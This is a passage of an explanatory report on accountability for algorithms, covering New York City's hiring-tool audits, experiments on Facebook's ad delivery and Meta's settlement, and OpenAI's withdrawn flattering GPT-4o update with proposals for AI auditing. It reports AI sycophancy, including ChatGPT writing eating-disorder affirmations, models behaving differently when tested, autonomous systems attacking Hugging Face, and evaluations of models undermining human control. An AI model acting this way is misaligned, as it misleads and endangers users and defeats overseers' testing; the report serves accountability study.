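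An employer's lawyers could have sound reasons to advise against publishing an audit. A rejected applicant or the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could use a low published ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. The fine for withholding an audit is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit could cost much more. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, was for only $365,000, but an employer who withholds an audit is unlikely to pay any fine unless somebody notices, so publishing could still be the greater financial risk.

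If the auditors are right, changing how they are paid would solve only part of the problem, because clients that received unfavourable findings were able to keep them private. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcement agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. Requiring auditors to send their reports directly to the agency would also help, because clients could no longer suppress them.

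### The state examines the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In it, the Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same group and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, their data and methods, the auditors' independence and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, has an interest in stricter enforcement because it sells such audits. It produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper, whose clients include employers, gives the same numbers for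 the two reviews.

Nobody has established how many of the 17 potential violations are real. But the choice of companies probably made DCWP's task easier than it should have been. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team work. All of these companies had published something, so in this review DCWP could not detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious violation.

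DCWP depended on complaints to find such employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and reporting problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency's website did not clearly explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, and its records often omitted what a complaint was about or how it ended.

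There were few real complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a technology vendor, reports a total of two in two years. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council only that the number was not significant. A low number is poor evidence of compliance. Employers who give applicants no notice are the least likely to receive complaints, because those applicants have no reason to suspect that software rejected them.

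Mayuga, who then led DCWP, said the agency had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first". The city's Office of Technology and Innovation could have supplied some of the expertise, but the Comptroller found that DCWP had not consulted it when judging potential violations. DCWP also had not used its own formal enforcement workbook.

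The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures, technical advice on the audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to look systematically for unreported violations, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is circular, because an agency that waits for complaints will find little evidence of violations that applicants cannot see.

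Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to start investigations itself. The Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could fix much of the problem without a new law.

### Enforcement in 2026

Soon after the Comptroller's audit, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine to lead DCWP. Levine had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. By April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was advising companies to reassess how they comply with the city's rules. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, reports that DCWP has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies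 to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

It is unclear whether any of this has led to a penalty under Local Law 144. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) listed three important developments in the regulation of AI at work, and their example from New York City was still the Comptroller's audit, which suggests that no prominent case had followed by then. DCWP sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies in February, but it presented them as part of "Fee Free February", a campaign against predatory agencies, rather than as a check on hiring software (DCWP, 2026).

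New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

Private lawsuits may put more pressure on employers than DCWP does. New York law now states that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. The law firm Schwartz & Perry describes this as a new basis for workers' claims over hiring algorithms. Such claims could make biased tools more expensive to use, but they could also give employers another reason to withhold an unfavourable audit, unless the fine for doing so becomes a real threat.

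### The case for a flawed first law

Wright and colleagues still think the law has achieved something. They draw on the argument that disclosure rules often help mainly by building capacity. To commission an audit, an employer has to find out what its software does, record the results and discuss whether it needs the tool. The law also created a market for auditors, who can try out methods and learn what data they need. Eleven auditing firms appear in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

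There is some evidence for this defence. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others that avoided them even though nobody was enforcing the law. The published audits are poor, but they allowed Gerchick and colleagues to identify specific faults in the rules. With outside researchers' lists of audits, the Comptroller could then test DCWP's work.

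But much of this capacity came from universities and a civil liberties group, which collected the documents without any help from the law. A market for audits can also entrench bad practices if clients come to expect a cheap calculation on pooled data. The defence is therefore stronger if the city now uses what it has learned to amend the law.

Wright and colleagues suggest amending the law to cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight an employer says it gives the result. This would end most of the uncertainty about who has to comply. They also suggest that the city set a minimum impact ratio. They acknowledge that any minimum would be arbitrary, but employers would then have to fix a tool that fell below it. Finally, they discuss a "safe harbour", which would protect employers who publish honest results from some legal liability.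 This would encourage disclosure, but it could deprive rejected applicants of the evidence they need to sue.

Their last proposal concerns the people who would replace the algorithms. If fewer employers use hiring algorithms, algorithmic bias will decrease, but hiring may not become fairer. An applicant who sees an impact ratio of 0.75 and asks for a human reviewer cannot tell whether the ratio for human reviewers is 0.9 or 0.6. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' mistakes the same way it measured Smart Check's, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to do the same for their recruiters.

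## Facebook's ad delivery: outside experiments that led to a legal remedy

New York's bias audits cover people who have already applied for a job. Software also affects who applies, because it decides who sees the ad. Researchers have bought ads on Facebook to test how it makes this choice, without access to its code or internal data. The company, now called Meta, later agreed to change how it delivers housing ads, under US court supervision.

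### Targeting and delivery

An advertiser on Facebook writes an ad, sets a budget and chooses whom to target, for example all adults in North Carolina. The budget rarely covers everyone targeted, so Facebook chooses who actually sees the ad, which is called delivery. Whenever Facebook has space to show someone an ad, it runs an automatic auction among the ads that target that person and bids on the advertisers' behalf. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also considers how likely the person is to respond and the ad's estimated quality. An employer can therefore target men and women equally and still reach mostly men.

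Early criticism concerned targeting. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude users with certain "ethnic affinities" from seeing a housing ad. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, pointed out that this would not fix delivery and might make delivery matter more, because advertisers with fewer targeting options would aim at larger audiences and leave Facebook more choice over who saw the ads. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even without such targeting.

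### One audience, many ads

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They ran the ads in groups, at the same time and with the same target audience, and varied only one feature within each group. Rival advertisers and the time of day affected every ad in a group alike, so any difference in who saw the ads had to come from that feature.

The researchers first tested whether an ad's budget affects who sees it. They ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45% male for the most expensive ones. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions to show them ads. In the later experiments, the researchers kept the budget the same.

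The researchers next compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics. More than 75% of the people who saw the bodybuilding ad were men, and more than 90% of those who saw the cosmetics ad were women. To find out which part of the ads mattered, they reduced both to a link and a blank picture. The audience was then 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the words changed little, but restoring the pictures brought back the large gap.

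Differences in which ad men and women clicked on do not seem to explain the gap between the two audiences, which was there from the start. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences switched within an hour, although men and women had not noticeably changed how often they clicked.

The researchers then made five stereotypically masculine pictures and five stereotypically feminine ones 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but software could still read the image data. Among users across the United States, the audience was 58% male for the ads with masculine pictures and 44% male for those with feminine pictures. Users could not have reacted to differences they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures itself.

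#### Jobs and homes

Facebook reports the sex of an ad's viewers but not their race. North Carolina's public voter records do list race, so the researchers built an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from other parts. A viewer's location then indicated their probable race. About 10% of deliveries went to people outside these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

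The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job to this audience for 24 hours, using five photographs for each. Lumber job ads reached people who were 90% male and 72% white. Supermarket cashier ads reached people who were 85% female, and taxi driver ads reached people who were 75% Black. Most of the differences between pairs of jobs remained statistically significant after correcting for 55 comparisons.

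The racial makeup of audiences for housing ads varied too. About 73% of the people who saw ads for luxury rentals were Black, compared with 51% for cheap houses to buy. This difference between ads that ran side by side is the evidence of skew. The 73% alone doesn't show bias, because a control ad unrelated to housing reached a similar audience. A larger share of the Black voters on the list may have had Facebook accounts, for example.

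The experiments showed that Facebook's delivery could skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser had not. They did not show how Facebook delivers job ads in general, or which features of the job and housing ads its software had responded to. They also did not show unlawful discrimination, since Facebook could argue that more men than women were qualified for lumber work.

### Pizza drivers and grocery drivers

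Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to deal with that defence. US employment law allows some preferences based on the qualifications a job needs. The researchers therefore advertised pairs of real vacancies that had similar requirements, at companies whose workforces differed:

| Job | Company or industry with more men | Company or industry with more women |
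|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than 50% of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales assistant | A car dealer (17.9% of the industry's sales staff are women) | A jeweller (62% of the industry's sales staff are women) |

Someone qualified to deliver pizza is probably also qualified to deliver groceries. If Domino's and a grocery delivery company run ads for drivers at the same time and for the same audience, and the Domino's ad reaches a larger share of men, a difference in qualifications is unlikely to explain the gap. Facebook's software may instead have learned from past data which sort of person tends to respond to each company.

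#### Comparing two proportions

The researchers ran the same pairs of ads on LinkedIn, and one of those comparisons shows how the test works. Where they could infer the viewer's sex, the Domino's ad had 241 impressions (showings of the ad) among men and 233 among women. Instacart's had 194 among men and 232 among women. The shares that went to women were

Domino's: 233 / 474 = 49.2%

Instacart: 232 / 426 = 54.5%

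The difference is 5.3 percentage points, in the direction one would expect if LinkedIn reproduced the existing workforces. To judge whether chance could explain it, the test first pools the two ads, which gives a share of 465 / 900 = 51.7%. It then calculates the standard error:

√(0.517 × 0.483 × (1/474 + 1/426)) = 0.033

The observed difference of 0.053 is about 1.6 times its standard error of 0.033. The researchers required at least 1.96, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, so this comparison does not establish a skew.

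On Facebook, all nine comparisons (three pairs of jobs, each with three audiences) passed the threshold in the expected direction. For the sales jobs, the differences were at least 11 standard errors. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons passed, and it did so narrowly. If LinkedIn's delivery were neutral, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 37% of the time.

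This doesn't prove that LinkedIn's delivery was neutral. The same 5.3-point gap would have been statistically significant with twice as many impressions. LinkedIn also hid the location of between 31% and 44% of the impressions in this audience, so the researchers could not infer those viewers' sex. But the gaps followed no pattern. The software pair differed by half a point, and the sales pair differed by six points in the opposite direction from the sex difference between the two workforces.

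#### Qualifications or clicks

The paired design does not rule out a difference in interest between men and women. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart ad, and an advertiser who asks for as many applicants as possible could be said to have requested this result. Imana and colleagues therefore repeated the Facebook test, this time asking Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for each kind of job they remained statistically significant in at least two of the three audiences, so the advertiser's goal may have increased the skew but could not explain all of it.

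A court would have to decide whether the remaining skew was illegal. Imana and colleagues argued that Facebook might be breaking employment law, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether that law applied to advertising platforms.

### The case against Meta

The legal action over housing ads began before the experiments were published. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opened a complaint about Facebook's targeting and delivery in August 2018 and charged the company with discrimination on 28 March 2019. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the ad delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their results on 3 April.

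The results undermined that reply and probably strengthened the government's position. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, say that academic research, journalism and civil rights audits showed the need for a change. But the case never went to trial, so no judge weighed the experiments, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much they contributed to the outcome.

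The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to National Mortgage Professional's *D.O.J. Settlement*. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. The other terms, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), were more demanding:

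- Meta had to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers.
- It had to build a "Variance Reduction System" to bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer to the audience the advertiser had targeted.
- It had to agree numerical targets for this system with the government by December 2022. Otherwise the settlement would lapse and the government could go back to court.
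- An independent reviewer would check the results every four months, and a judge could settle disputes.

The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023, after a short extension. This kept the settlement in force until 27 June 2026.

### How the Variance Reduction System changes an auction

The system compares two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads in that time count for more. The *actual audience* is everyone who has seen this housing ad. The "variance" is the share of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match.

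Suppose that men account for 50% of the eligible audience's impressions but only 35% of the impressions of one ad for a flat. Women then account for 50% and 65%, and the variance is

½ × (|0.50 − 0.35| + |0.50 − 0.65|) = 0.15, or 15%

To reduce it, the system changes Meta's bids. In the auction, each ad gets a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man opens Facebook and the ad for the flat has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.10. Its total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.30, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.33. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the value rises to 12 × 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.34, and the ad for the flat wins. The system can also lower bids for people in a group that has seen the ad too often.

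The software chooses these adjustments using the latest measurement of the variance and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad. It does not receive any individual's sex or race. To measure the variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles, estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Advertisers never learn how the system changed their bids.

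### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement required only a certain share of housing ads to have a variance within a limit of 10% or 5%. In a letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets for this share that rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the first and last targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, alongside later results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

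| Share of ads within the limit | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a slightly lower set of targets that included smaller ads, with at least 300 impressions.

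Meta proposed and paid the independent reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad, and got exactly the same percentages as Meta. It did not run its own ads, so it had little way to check whether the totals were right.

Imana and colleagues write that the reviewer, Guidehouse, "simply computes" the figures. This is a little unfair, because Guidehouse also created artificial data to test how Meta samples users, estimates race and adds noise. It found that some samples were smaller than Meta had requested and that some impressions were missing from the calculations, but that these problems were too small to change the outcome.

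Guidehouse could ask Meta for more information. If Meta refused and talks failed, the government and Meta had to take the dispute to court. But Guidehouse was entitled only to information it needed to check the agreed targets, and those targets did not cover what the ads cost or how many people saw them.

### Testing the remedy from outside

Imana and colleagues (2025) found three weaknesses in the targets. First, the targets count impressions instead of people, so delivery counts as equal when 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. Second, the targets give every ad the same weight, however many impressions it gets. Using data on 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, the researchers calculated that a platform could leave uncorrected the largest 19% of ads, which account for about 79% of all impressions, and still meet the 81% target for race. The researchers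 do not claim that Meta did this. Third, a platform can reduce the gap between two groups by showing the ad to fewer people in the group that sees it more, without showing it to more people in the other group.

To test the system itself, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad because they had inferred from public statements that this would switch the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. None was for housing, since Meta may reject undeclared housing ads and penalise the advertiser.

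The system made delivery more even by race. The variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons by race without the system, but was below 10% in all 18 with it and below 5% in 15. Delivery by sex usually needed little correction. These figures somewhat overstate the system's effect, because outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline for the eligible audience. The researchers estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads on which the system was running, so those ads were necessarily close to it on average. The change in individual ads is more convincing. The audience for the hair product was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% with it.

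But the ads that Meta treated as housing ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Three of these compared men and women, and one compared Black and white users. The two copies of each ad ran in separate audiences to stop them from competing with each other. Differences in competition for those audiences may therefore account for part of these figures. Still, a remedy for unequal access to housing ads is less valuable if fewer people see the ads.

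The researchers also tried a simpler method, dividing each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons, this method reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and many advertisers do not know the race of the people they target, so Meta would have to divide the money for them. But the experiment suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's design and that fairer delivery could cost less.

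#### Job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. It had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) that the reviewer had verified its compliance for housing. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product ad to be a job or credit ad, its audience remained 55% to 60% Black. The variance stayed above 10%, similar to the result with no declaration.

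The researchers tested only one ad this way, with three audiences, so the result may not hold for job and credit ads in general, but it suggests that Meta applied the system more strictly where it had legally binding targets and a reviewer. Outside experiments had shown skewed delivery of job ads as well as housing ads, but the settlement covered only housing. Such experiments can supply evidence of a problem, but the Fair Housing Act gave the government grounds to sue. Without such a law, Meta could have acknowledged the skew and left it in place.

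### After June 2026

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending Meta's duty under it to run the system, meet the targets and pay for a reviewer. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running or whether anything has replaced the agreement. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, Meta still had a help page in September about ads in its special categories for housing, jobs and financial services. The page does not establish that Meta still adjusts the bids for such ads.

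The Fair Housing Act still applies. In the settlement, the government gave up the claims it had against Meta as of June 2022 and promised not to bring related lawsuits while the agreement lasted. That promise has ended, so the government appears free to sue over how Meta has delivered housing ads since then. It would need current evidence, but Meta no longer has to produce reports for a reviewer.

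Outsiders could collect some of that evidence by repeating the 36 paired tests, which would cost about $1,440 in ads. But they would depend on Meta to accept the ads, let them upload lists of voters and report viewers' locations. If Meta stopped reporting locations, the researchers' method of estimating race would no longer work.

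## ChatGPT's flattering update: release tests and behaviour in use

Researchers who test Facebook's ad delivery can measure one clear result, which is who saw the ad. Chatbots are harder to test because people use them for almost anything. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT in several ways, released it, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model seeks human approval, for example by being overly agreeable, instead of improving its answers. It can be harmful. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

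### Five days in April

The update changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI starts to release the update, and finishes on Friday.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** Staff watch early usage and feedback. By Sunday they can see that the model is not behaving as intended.
- **Late on Sunday:** OpenAI edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly.
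- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI begins to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, described how the company trains and tests its updates. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

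### How training came to reward agreement

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts. OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

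A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user with one month's savings plans to quit a job and sell candles. The model could write a careful answer or a flattering one:

| | Main signal | Thumbs-up signal |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If only the main signal counts, the careful answer wins. If the thumbs-up signal gets 40% of the weight, the scores become

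careful: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

and training now favours flattery, although nobody has decided that it should.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more flattering.

### What the release tests reported

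| Check | What it examined | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Small user trial (an A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour felt right to experienced staff in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
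| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it, and OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone.

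The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it measured users' approval, and training had already rewarded answers that users might approve of. Flattery improves a model's results on such a test. Evaluators of the Epic sepsis model faced a similar problem when they counted scores that had risen because doctors had already ordered antibiotics.

OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts because users had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call". That judgement is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight these doubts deserved at the time.

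The company promised several changes:

- to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a release, even on the basis of subjective judgement;
- to add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
- to give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

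The first promise addresses the April mistake most directly, but it is the hardest to verify because only OpenAI knows which updates it has blocked.

### What outsiders could check

Anyone with an account could observe the flattery, save the replies and compare them with older ones. Users' complaints were therefore good evidence that the behaviour existed. Because people share the most absurd replies, the complaints were a poor guide to how common it was. After OpenAI restored the earlier version, ChatGPT users could no longer test the flattering one.

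Almost everything known about the cause came from OpenAI. Its accounts omit the test scores, the number of users in the trial, the reward weights and what the testers wrote. The explanation is plausible, and more credible because it is unflattering to the company, but OpenAI chose what to include. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an account without a forum, because no one with the power to impose consequences had required it.

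OpenAI still deserves credit for withdrawing the update quickly. It took a weekend to detect the update's effects, while Facebook took about two years to detect the effects of the weight it gave to angry reactions. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

### One model in many settings

Unlike the rent-subsidy tool, a general-purpose model has no single task on which an auditor could measure its error rate. The same model may answer a teenager's questions in ChatGPT, write code for a bank and sort a shop's complaints, with different instructions and tools each time.

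Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe several ways in which a correct finding about one part of a developer's work can mislead people about the whole. Three of them help to explain why a model like GPT-4o is hard to audit:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier version, such as one that the company built for a particular customer or uses internally.
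- **Configuration drift.** The model stays the same, but someone changes its instructions, filters, memory or access to tools. OpenAI's emergency edit on Sunday night was a deliberate change of this kind, and an auditor who studied only the model's parameters would have missed it.
- **Unsafe combinations.** Parts that pass their tests separately fail together, as the changes in the April update may have done.

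An auditor who tested ChatGPT with 20 sets of instructions, and with three tools and memory each switched on or off, would have to cover 20 × 8 × 2 = 320 combinations. With 100 test questions for each, the auditor would have to judge 32,000 answers, and most of these would still be replies to a single message instead of a long conversation. Memory needs testing because OpenAI saw cases in which it made sycophancy worse. By May 2025 the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the auditor would soon have to repeat the tests.

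Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested and behave differently, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work with OpenAI.

### What developers publish

Developers publish a system card for major launches, which describes the model's behaviour, its risks and the tests it went through. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards vary greatly in how they describe outside testing. Many leave out the methods, and some do not name the evaluators.

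OpenAI says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, and admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. A better system card for the original GPT-4o would not have helped, because the update changed how the model behaved.

### Studying conversations after release

A company can also study how people use a model after its release, but reading their private conversations would be intrusive. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations with its model Claude without showing them to analysts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, outlines how Clio works. The example in these steps is invented.

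1. **Extract.** A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details. "My boss Karen in Leeds humiliated me, should I resign?" becomes "asks for advice on leaving a job".
2. **Cluster.** Software groups similar answers, and each group receives a summary.
3. **Filter.** The system removes groups that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
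4. **Check.** A language model grades each summary for privacy from 1 (it contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).
5. **Arrange.** The system sorts the remaining groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "personal advice" to "leaving a job".

To detect flattery, an analyst would have to ask a different question in the first step, such as whether the reply endorsed the user's plan, because knowing that 40,000 people asked about leaving a job would not reveal it. If the share of endorsements rose from 55% to 80% in the days after an update, while users' plans were no more sensible than before, the company would have a strong warning. This analysis would also cover ordinary conversations, which users do not post online.

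This method depends on the model that reads the conversations, which may not recognise flattery if it is too agreeable itself. The privacy safeguards have a similar weakness. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages if the safeguards fail in related ways. Summaries could also reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic regularly audits these safeguards.

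The more important limit for accountability is that only people with access to the conversations can run such an analysis, so outsiders see only the results the company publishes.

They have two other sources. One is incident reports, which journalists, users and researchers collect in public databases. Brundage and colleagues compared their list of risks with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the list covered all the seriously harmful incidents involving advanced general-purpose AI. Such a database helps auditors decide what to look for, but it cannot show how often something happens, because it doesn't record how many conversations went well.

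The other source is testing the finished product by sending it prompts, as most outside evaluators do. They could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy this way, but only after its release, when people were already using it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine leading AI developers as whole companies, using confidential information. They define four levels, so that readers can tell how much an audit's conclusion is worth:

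| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety measures | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, test logs and interviews across the company | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
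| 3, high | Several years; all models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

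They recommend that all such developers be audited to at least level 1, and that the most advanced soon be audited to level 2. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They consider a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, one of the first level 1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might commit sabotage, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

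A level 1 audit would probably not have prevented the April release, because its auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, auditors read release checklists and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. They could have learned that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and that some testers were uneasy.

The auditors would also have needed to know that an update was coming. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically after any material change, but they acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of "material". OpenAI misjudged the size of the April update, so letting the developer decide whether a change is material would be risky.

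### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some outside evaluators now work on the developers' premises. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to admitting "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar promise after the disclosure that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

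In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies use AI to build more powerful AI. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different voluntary programmes for independent evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a programme with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human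 control.

Transluce's task is the most relevant to the mistake of April 2025, when OpenAI's tests gave good results because they left out the behaviour that mattered. In a six-week pilot, Transluce's staff will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Someone who reviews the tests is better placed to notice what they omit than someone who only reads the scores.

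Even so, these evaluators mainly study the developer. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone must separately assess how a model works in a particular high-risk setting. A team at OpenAI's offices will not learn what happens when a clinic adds the model to its booking system.

### Secrecy, cost and independence

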